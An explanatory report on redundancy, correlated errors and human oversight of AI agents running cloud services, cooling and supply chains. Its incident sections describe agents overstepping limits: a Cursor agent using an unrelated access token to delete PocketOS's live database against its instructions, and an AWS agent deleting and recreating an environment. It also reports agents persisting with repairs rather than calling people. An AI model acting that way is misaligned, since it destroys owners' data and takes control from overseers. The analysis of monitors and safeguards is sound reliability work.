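In the last row, a majority vote of three agents is wrong as often as a single agent. If each agent failed on 80% of the hard cases, the majority would fail on about 90% of them, so voting would be worse than using one agent. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition that must hold for several versions to be better than one.

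A system with a safe state can stop whenever two programs disagree, so it doesn't need a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways switched its signals near Gothenburg to red if two programs gave different results. A joint failure goes unnoticed only if both programs give the same or nearly the same wrong answer.

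### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming means writing several versions of a program from one specification and combining their outputs by vote. Its supporters expected programmers who worked separately to make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

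The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. In fact, this happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed at once. One version from the University of California, Irvine, failed in 97 cases, and a version from the University of Virginia failed in 94 of the same cases, when less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

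About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment used a small program, casual classroom methods and too little testing. In their own study of six versions of a program, each written in a different language, developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

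Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures seemed unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would predict this if the difficulty lay in the input. Knight and Leveson also point out that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left programmers less room to differ.

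Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, because their critics had not measured joint failures. A later NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, measured them in 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that the programs did not fail independently, and one of their critics was on the study team. However, both experiments used small programs written by students, so neither shows how strongly correlated failures would be in industrial software.

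Voting substantially reduced failures in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average version failed in 0.07% of cases and the average group of three in 0.004%, an improvement by a factor of about 18. In the NASA study the factor was 30. If failures had been independent, the factor in Knight and Leveson's data would have been about 600, so an engineer who multiplied the versions' failure rates would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

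### Errors shared by language models

N-version programming remained rare outside safety-critical work because each version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. Language models also make it cheap to run several agents on one problem, but the agents' models may share much of their training text, so they may not fail independently.

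*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
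| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing two weak agents with two strong ones will therefore reduce errors, but when both agents do err, they may be more likely to make the same error.

These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so the share of all cases in which a comparison misses an error also depends on how often both are wrong. If two agents both fail in 2.5% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, comparing their answers misses the error in 1.5% of cases and raises an alarm in the other 1%. The 60% may not apply to agents that repair cloud services, because they can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question allows.

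*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are also correlated, with an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts at that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors are uncorrelated. Some of the correlation may come from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough.

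### Agents that share a model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied how much two agents had in common. Pan and colleagues cite this work when they warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

In the main experiment, one agent completed a retail or financial task, such as applying refund rules or checking transaction limits, and handed its work to a second agent. Ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from another vendor. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand and ran 6,000 tasks in each condition.

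| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When the agents shared a model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one did. The odds that the second agent failed were about 780 times as high if the first had failed as if it had succeeded. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this ratio to about 130 or 110, depending on the vendor. The difference between those two ratios was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports using a different model but not requiring a different vendor. Even the lower ratio is far above 1, the value if the agents failed independently.

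In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second one's failure. Smaller experiments removed this effect by having agents work on the same task without seeing one another's output. Two agents with the same model still failed together in about 83–85% of the tasks in which either failed. With different models, the share fell to between 62% and 64% in a test with three worker agents. These results are closer than the handoff results to what an owner would see with redundant agents.

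The effect of shared failures depends on how the agents are connected. They make a redundant pair less reliable, because the pair fails only when both agents fail. A chain in which both agents must succeed becomes more reliable, since failures that coincide spoil fewer tasks. In the same-model handoff, both agents succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38.1% expected if their failures were independent. Assuming independence therefore underestimated the chain's reliability, and it would greatly overestimate that of a redundant pair.

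The agents in this study failed much more often than a plant owner would accept. In a further test, the first agent used a stronger model, Grok 4.5, and failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent also failed all 33. This suggests that dependence persists at low failure rates, although the first agent may have passed its errors to the second in the handoff. The tasks covered only two fields. The different models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better or worse one.

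Older kinds of learned component also share errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues of a system that classified network intrusions and hospital readmissions. The system combined a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a method that looks up similar past cases, and a third model. The components erred together about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and 57% of errors occurred when the components agreed. Using different algorithms therefore did not make the errors independent.

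### Agents that check other agents

A reviewing agent often uses the same model as the agent it reviews, with different instructions. Kim and colleagues show how this can fail. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

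Agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. In Jarmak's extreme case, two graders pass everything and so agree 100% of the time. To learn whether reviewers detect faults, an owner has to give them plans with known faults and count how many they reject.

A review can still help when both agents use the same model, because judging a plan is a different task from writing one. In Bindschaedler's simulations, having a second GPT-4 agent review the first one's plans cut the share of incidents with harmful outcomes from 24% to 4%. But an owner can't treat the 4% as the product of two independent failure rates, and it may be higher for faults that both agents misunderstand.

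Pan and colleagues note that a reviewing stage without new, relevant information only reprocesses what the earlier stage had, and may lose details. They recommend that agents keep their judgements separate until there is a good reason to combine them. Otherwise the second agent may adopt the first one's mistake, and a group of agents that talk freely can settle on a false consensus.

### What makes a second check more independent

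A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. The table compares ways to check the temperature predictions of the data hall's learned controller. The comparison rests on engineering reasoning because none of these experiments tested a learned controller against a physical calculation.

| Second check | What it shares with the controller | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
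| A copy of the same network | Training data, design and sensor | A computer fault that affects only one copy |
| Another kind of learned model, trained on the same records | Training data and sensor | Errors peculiar to one type of model |
| The same network with a separate sensor | Training data and design | A faulty sensor reading |
| A calculation of heat produced and removed | Measurements of heat load and pump status | Bad predictions in unfamiliar conditions |
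| A fixed temperature limit with its own sensor | Almost nothing | Overheating from any cause, but only after the air has warmed |

The heat calculation is a simple physical model that compares the heat the servers produce with the heat the running pumps can remove. It needs no training data, so it works as well on a record hot day as on any other. But it assumes that the pumps deliver their rated cooling, so a worn pump would make it wrong, whereas a network trained on recent measurements might have learned to allow for the wear.

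Suppose the network fails in half of the hottest 10% of cases, and the heat calculation fails in half of the 10% of cases when a pump is badly worn. Each then fails in 5% of all cases. How often they fail together depends on how often heat and worn pumps coincide.

| When pumps are badly worn | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
| Only in hot weather | 2.5% |
| Equally often in all weather | 0.25% |
| Never in hot weather | 0% |

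The calculation and the network differ as much in the first row as in the last, so a difference in method is not enough by itself to make their failures independent. The owner can make them fail together less often than independent agents would by scheduling maintenance so that the conditions in which each is weak never overlap, for instance by replacing worn pumps before summer.

For a cloud agent, the best second check is often a new measurement. In SREGym's faulty-disk problem, a vote among the agents would have confirmed their wrong diagnosis, but a short conventional program that tests the disk could have exposed the error. Rule-based checks can also catch errors that agents share, where engineers can write the rule, such as one that blocks the deletion of a database in use. However, they can't determine whether a reasonable-looking repair addresses the real cause.

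All these checks can fail together if they share a mistaken requirement. If the owner has set the temperature limit too high, for example, the network, the heat calculation and the safety trip will all enforce the wrong limit.

### Measuring how much credit redundancy deserves

The most direct way to measure whether two redundant agents fail independently is to run both on the same cases and count how often each fails, how often both fail, and how often they give the same wrong answer. Scoring should use facts such as whether the service recovered, because a model used as a judge may share the agents' errors.

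If two agents each fail in 5% of cases, 2,000 cases would be enough to distinguish the three assumptions in the first table. The agents should fail together in about five cases if they are independent, 32 if they share 30% of their failures, and 50 if one case in ten is hard. A service with 20 incidents a month would take more than eight years to produce that many cases, so the company would have to replay past incidents or inject faults. Replays must include rare and difficult cases in realistic proportions, because those cases largely determine the joint failure rate.

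Whether redundant agents appear independent also depends on the statistic used. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, when at least one agent in a pair failed a task, both failed 74% of the time if their models came from the same vendor and 79% if they came from different vendors. The same-vendor share was lower mainly because the second agent in that pair, which used a weaker model, failed alone in 757 tasks, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that using one vendor is safer. Judged by this share alone, a redundant pair can appear more independent when one agent is made worse.

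Groups of three or more agents need further measurements, because the failure rates of single agents and pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which three components have the same individual and pairwise success rates under two patterns of dependence, but all three succeed in 39% of cases under one and 33% under the other. Fitting a standard dependence model to such data can produce a precise but wrong estimate. In their simulation, a lower limit that should have held in 95% of trials held in 36% with 250 observations and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

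An alternative is to calculate the worst result compatible with the measured rates, which gives a cautious guarantee without assuming that the agents fail independently. Four agents that used the same model all succeeded in 53% of 717 tasks. Using only the rates for single agents and pairs, the method could guarantee just 25%, at 95% confidence. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%.

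Measuring how often two agents fail together becomes impractical when the claimed rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that two agents fail together less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without a joint failure, however small the product of their individual failure rates. The pair would need the same amount of testing if it were a single system.

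## Whether monitors and people can intervene in time

Redundant agents can all approve the same bad command, so an owner may want a monitor or a person to stop it. The process safety time limits what either can do. In the data hall, the worst command damages the servers in six minutes and the backup cooling needs four, so everything that comes before starting the backup has to fit into two minutes:

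detection + diagnosis + decision + recovery < process safety time.

If software checks the temperature once a minute, detection alone can take one of those two minutes. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice the alarm and 20 more to find the right screen then has 20 seconds to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. The trip is faster because it starts the backup at a fixed temperature, without a diagnosis. Thapa and colleagues make the time from detection to containment one of five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure, and an owner can measure that time in a drill.

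The alarm must also reach someone. In November 2026, chlorine injured 15 guests at a German theme park hotel after a Microsoft outage blocked the warnings, according to *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026). Similarly, an overheating alarm that runs on the servers in the data hall may fail just when the hall overheats.

### Monitors that judge the learned component

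A temperature limit triggers only after the air has warmed. A competence monitor is meant to give earlier warning by assessing whether the learned component is operating in conditions it can handle.

One method measures how far current conditions are from the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hall's records have an average outdoor temperature of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and an average heat load of 180 kW with a standard deviation of 30 kW. The workload agent sends jobs where cooling is cheap, so heavy loads have mostly come on cool days, and the correlation r between temperature and load is −0.6. If a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which today's temperature and load exceed their averages, the squared distance is

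D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

This is the two-variable form of the Mahalanobis distance. On a 32 °C afternoon with a load of 225 kW, a and b are both 1.5 and D² is 11.25. On an 8 °C day with the same load, D² is only 2.8. If the records follow a normal distribution, about 1% of ordinary readings have a D² above 9.2. A monitor with that threshold would pass the cold day but flag the hot afternoon, even though neither the temperature nor the load that afternoon is unusual by itself.

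Distance is only a rough guide to how well the network will perform. The network may extrapolate well to an unusual day, and a corroded sensor that reads 20 °C instead of 23 °C makes a dangerous state look familiar. The method also needs a short list of measurements, which an agent that reads free text from log files does not have.

A second method estimates the component's uncertainty. Engineers can train five networks on the same records from different random starting points and compare their predictions. The predictions usually agree where records are plentiful and differ where records are scarce. Google's cooling system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and Luo and colleagues widened their safety margins when their networks were uncertain. But networks trained on the same records can agree on a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues found that language-model agents' stated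 confidence had become better at separating successes from failures on only one of two benchmarks.

Drift tests look for a gradual change over many decisions. A common one, the cumulative sum, adds up prediction errors:

S = max(0, previous S + e − k)

where e is the measured peak temperature minus the predicted one, and k is an allowance for small errors. Let k be 0.1 °C, and let the alarm sound when S exceeds 2 °C. If a worn pump makes the air 0.3 °C warmer than predicted each time, S grows by 0.2 °C per decision and passes the limit at the eleventh, after 55 minutes. That is soon enough to plan a repair but far too late for a six-minute hazard.

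All these monitors must trade missed detections against false alarms. The cooling controller makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises about 1,050 false alarms, or three a day. If the controller faces conditions it can't handle in ten decisions a year and the monitor catches nine, fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. An operator would soon stop treating the alarms as urgent. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to ten a year, but it would also miss more of the genuine cases.

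The same monitor could work well as an automatic switch. If each false alarm switches the hall to the conventional rules for half an hour, the owner loses the learned controller's savings for about an hour and a half a day, or 6% of the time. An automatic switch keeps responding however many alarms are false, so a monitor that raises too many false alarms to be useful for alerting a person may still be good enough to trigger a safe, inexpensive fallback.

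An owner should be cautious about a quoted detection rate. Ordinary operation shows how often a monitor raises false alarms, but the missed-detection rate depends on which abnormal conditions the testers chose. A monitor that catches 90% of test cases with hot weather and worn pumps may catch none of the cases caused by a blocked air filter.

### What automation does to its supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. Designers leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch for rare faults, but even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The operator's skill at manual control also fades through lack of use.

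Taking over is also hard because an operator called in by an alarm first has to find out what the plant has been doing and what it is likely to do next, which someone already running it by hand would know. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator.

The controller at Yokkaichi has been in routine use for more than four years. Operators who joined after it was introduced may have had little practice in adjusting the two valves every 15 minutes, and they would have to do so in conditions the controller could not handle. Even operators who had controlled the column by hand were unsure when to intervene. During the 35-day run, they called a colleague to ask whether they should stop the controller when it was working well.

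The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. A person may miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow a wrong recommendation even though the available readings contradict it. Thapa and colleagues group this bias with unsafe handovers and decisions made at machine speed, because each can prevent the person formally in charge from intervening in time.

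An approval step avoids the time limit because nothing happens until the person agrees, but the bias can still affect that person's decision. Suppose an agent proposes 50 changes a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer sees a harmful change about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. The owner can test whether the reviewer would notice it by mixing changes with known faults into the queue in a test environment and counting how many the reviewer rejects. A legal duty to provide human oversight does not by itself make the reviewer catch more of them.

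### The AWS disruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The incident got little notice until February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that an agent had been involved, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. Amazon disputed the report in a public statement, and GeekWire compared the two accounts.

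| Question | Sources of the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the disruption? | Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role, which could happen with any tool or by hand |
| How serious was it? | A 13-hour interruption | A brief and extremely limited event, with no customer inquiries |
| Who could have stopped it? | The agent had its operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change | Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
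| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another Amazon AI tool | Not in AWS; the event took place elsewhere in Amazon |

*Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* (Landymore) reports that a senior AWS employee told a newspaper the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called them "user error, not AI error" and said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Employees also said the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

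Neither side disputes that an AI tool was in use or that the permissions were too broad, and Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same damage. But an agent chooses commands that its user did not specify, so a permission that a careful engineer would never use becomes more dangerous when an agent inherits it.

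The public accounts leave out what the engineer saw before the deletion. If Kiro asked for authorisation and the engineer gave it, the engineer could have stopped the change, and peer review only adds another reviewer who may also approve the request with little scrutiny. If the permissions let Kiro proceed without asking, nobody had a chance to intervene, and peer review is a strong remedy.

Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its statement did not include the figures an outsider would need to judge that claim, which are the number of changes engineers made with and without such tools and the number of each that went wrong.

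### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion of its main database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account:

1. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a mismatch in login credentials.
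2. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.
4. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the live database without asking for confirmation. The backups, stored in the same volume, went with it. This took nine seconds.

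Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway confirmed the central facts but disputed that the loss was permanent. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April. Crane also says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious.

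When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is good evidence that the instructions forbade destructive commands, because Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own. It is weaker evidence about why the agent sent the command, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards without a record of what caused the action. Whatever caused the command, a token with narrower permissions would have stopped it, while the written instructions did not.

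The danger was also visible before any agent was involved in this case. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions sent by software were immediate and permanent. Only deletions made by hand on Railway's website, where users are slower and more careful, could be undone, and only for 48 hours.

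Nobody can intervene in a nine-second process that gives no warning. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software, which in effect lengthens the process safety time from seconds to two days. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he could have reversed it easily under the new rule. Abdelwahab's general advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A delay helps only if somebody learns of the pending deletion. Google's system waited several weeks before cutting a computing quota, but the delay was useless because the system never notified anyone.

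Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the name of the volume, among other options, but this would not meet his standard because an agent could do that itself. Approval by text message would meet it if the agent has no access to the phone.

### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures in mid-November 2026 led many people to suspect AI agents. Microsoft's email service was down for almost a day, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had shorter disruptions. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the week had the most user complaints in a year, but that the previous 30 days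 had only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

None of the published causes is known to involve an agent. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*, and its later report also ruled out AI tools. At the FAA, a contractor's technician installed a router in Arkansas without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a defect, according to testimony in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The contractor blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the FAA had not confirmed when KSL published *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. Chase blamed an internal software bug. United cited only a technology problem, which is too vague to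 show whether an agent was involved.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, so administrators have to install patches more often. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributes the outages to companies patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale than before. Hurried patches could cause more outages. This explanation doesn't fit the FAA outage well, because that failure began with a hardware upgrade. Microsoft did introduce its defect in a software fix, but the company has not said that AI prompted the fix or that anyone rushed it.

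Microsoft's outage is still useful evidence about response times, because conventional automation spread it faster than people could diagnose it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) give the sequence, with times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July | A fix introduces a defect into the network gateway, which shows no effect for more than three months |
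| 12 November, 01:07 | Automation moves traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat service, to the gateway that also handles email |
| 16:20 | Customers begin to lose service. About 14% of the gateway's capacity is already offline |
| Within two hours | Automation redirects requests from failed servers to working ones, which then fail too. More than 80% stop responding |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that the problem is missing servers and not a surge in traffic |
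| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the defect on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends |

The engineers needed three hours to reach the right diagnosis, and by then most of the servers had been down for at least an hour. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier, and servers that returned to service failed again under the waiting traffic. A person watching this automation could have stopped the failures from spreading only by switching off traffic redirection before knowing why the servers were failing. Operators need advance permission to do that, because the natural response to failing servers is to keep moving work away from them.

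### Should agents be the first responders?

Boris Tane (2026), a software engineer who is building a company on the idea, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that people should no longer be the first to answer an alarm. Tane says companies set alarm thresholds high because human attention is scarce and each alarm may wake an engineer, so they miss early signs such as a slight rise in delays. Tane thinks agents could investigate every small anomaly, close the false alarms, fix what they can and call an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already collected.

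Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, in a similar role. *Claude on call* describes a case in which about 44 tests of a new service had stopped running. The engineer on duty asked Claude, which traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. This is encouraging, but Anthropic sells the model, and a missing test harms customers less directly than a failed service.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects many such repairs to succeed but worries about the incidents that agents cannot handle. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents will make these incidents worse by attempting repairs instead of stopping to call for help. Engineers who step in afterwards will have to understand the original fault and the agents' changes together, perhaps while the agents are still making more. He adds that a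 controller able to handle more situations has to be more complex, which makes its behaviour harder for people to predict.

Hochstein describes a future incident, so his argument rests more on plausibility than on past incidents, but some evidence supports it. In SREGym, STRATUS tried about twice as many repairs after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one, so engineers would tend to take over a more heavily altered system when the agent had misdiagnosed the fault. Abdelwahab likewise observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, though Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part in the PocketOS deletion.

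Tane wants many fixes to arrive as proposed code changes that an engineer accepts or rejects, which is a partial safeguard. But he also promises that engineers will be able to sleep at night. If an outage starts at 3 am, either the fix waits until someone wakes up to approve it, or the agent acts without approval, in which case Hochstein's warning applies.

Both can be right, because Tane is mostly concerned with the typical incident and Hochstein with the worst one. Suppose four in five incidents are routine and take people 30 minutes to fix, while the rest are hard and take 60. Suppose also that an agent fixes the routine ones in five minutes but fails on the hard ones.

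| Who responds | Routine incident | Hard incident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People first | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Agent first; calls a person after 20 minutes of failed repairs, which add 30 minutes to the person's work | 5 minutes | 110 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Agent first; calls a person after one failed repair at five minutes, which adds five minutes | 5 minutes | 70 minutes | 18 minutes |

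In the second row, the agent shortens the average incident but nearly doubles the length of the hard ones. Engineers also get less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. If the service has 20 incidents a month and six engineers share the duty, each engineer handles three or four a month without the agent but only one every six weeks with it, and that one is always hard.

Calling a person after the first failed repair looks best in the table only because the hypothetical agent fixes every routine incident on its first attempt. Real agents often need several attempts, and STRATUS repaired few of the AIOpsLab failures when it was allowed only one. An owner who required a call after one failure would wake engineers for most incidents.

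A better rule is to let the agent retry only after it has fully undone its previous attempt, and to set a deadline for calling a person. That person then faces the original fault, not a modified version. If the service is allowed 43 minutes of downtime a month and a person needs 30 minutes to repair a typical failure, the agent has at most 13 minutes before it must call someone. The agent should need approval for any action it cannot undo, however urgent the action seems.

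Tane suggests starting cautiously by giving an agent read-only access to the noisiest alarm and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. If the alarm sounds five times a day and the agent is right all 70 times, its error rate on that alarm is probably below about 4%. The owner would learn almost nothing from this trial about the hard incidents that worry Hochstein, because a noisy alarm mostly signals trivial ones. To learn about hard incidents, the owner has to stage them, let the agent fail, and measure how long the engineers take to recover. The drill should include cutting off the agent's permission to make changes, using a control that doesn't depend on the service under repair.

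## Whether the methods work in supply chains, where little can be undone

An owner can stop a cloud agent by removing its permission to make changes, and the servers will usually keep running. A system that orders stock can't be stopped as safely, because the shelves will empty. Its mistakes can take weeks to show. Each order also commits another firm, which may have bought materials or loaded a lorry before anyone notices that the quantity was wrong. A software rollback would correct the buyer's records but would not recall goods already shipped.

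Most of the harm is economic, such as unsold stock or lost sales, but a shortage of a medicine, a staple food or a spare part for critical equipment is a safety matter.

### How long a missed order stays hidden

In an invented example, a wholesaler sells 100 boxes of a medicine a day and keeps 600 in stock. It orders 100 boxes every day, and each order takes 14 days to arrive, so 1,400 boxes are normally on their way. On day 0 the ordering system stops placing orders.

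| Day | Boxes on the shelf | Shelf plus boxes on order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 14 | 600 | 600 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The shelf looks normal for two weeks because earlier orders keep arriving. But a new order must go out by day 6 to arrive before the medicine runs out, so an alarm based on shelf stock would sound at least eight days too late. The alarm has to be based on the total, with a threshold of 1,400 boxes, or 14 days of sales. Below that level, no ordinary order can prevent a shortage, just as braking can't save a car that has left its safe set. Six days is ample time for a person to intervene if someone is monitoring the total.

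Ordering too much is harder to correct. If the system buys 3,000 surplus boxes and the supplier won't take them back, the wholesaler can only stop ordering for 30 days and hope the medicine sells before it expires.

### The bullwhip effect

Each firm's orders are its supplier's demand. Orders usually vary more than the sales behind them, and the swings grow at each stage further from the customer. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect after noticing it in orders for nappies, which customers bought at a fairly constant rate. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues discuss five causes: forecasting, delivery times, batch ordering, inflated orders during shortages, and price promotions.

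They calculate how much the first two contribute. A retailer forecasts demand by averaging sales over the last p periods. Each period, it orders enough to bring its total stock up to the forecast for the next L periods, where L is the delivery time. If demand in each period is independent, then

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 4, the variance of orders is at least 2.5 times that of demand.

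A single unusual week shows why. Suppose sales are normally 100 a week and jump to 140 for one week. The four-week average rises by 10, so the target for two weeks of stock rises by 20, and the retailer orders 160 (the 140 sold plus 20). Four weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls by 20, and the retailer orders 80. A deviation of 40 in sales becomes deviations of 60 and −20 in orders. Their squares sum to 4,000, which is 2.5 times the square of 40.

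If each stage sees only the orders it receives, the ratios multiply. If every stage sees customer sales, the variance grows more slowly, because only the delivery times add up. The table assumes L = 2 and p = 4 at every stage.

| Orders placed by | Variance ratio without shared sales data (at least) | Variance ratio with shared sales data |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.3 | 5 |
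| Distributor | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 39 | 13 |

The formula assumes firms can return surplus stock at no cost, and it is exact only if the stock target is a simple multiple of the forecast. Chen and colleagues report that simulations without these simplifications gave similar results.

Every firm in this chain correctly follows a sensible rule, so the swings cause harm even though no component has failed. Averaging over eight weeks would lower the retailer's ratio to 1.6, but the retailer would then respond more slowly to a lasting change in demand. A learned forecaster that reacts strongly to recent sales can have the same effect as a short average. It may improve the retailer's own results while making the demand its suppliers face more erratic.

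### Language-model agents in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom simulation of a supply chain. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order each week. They pay for stock they hold and for orders they cannot yet fill. The players are not allowed to communicate, and only the retailer sees customer demand. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) applied reinforcement learning to the game to minimise the whole chain's costs.

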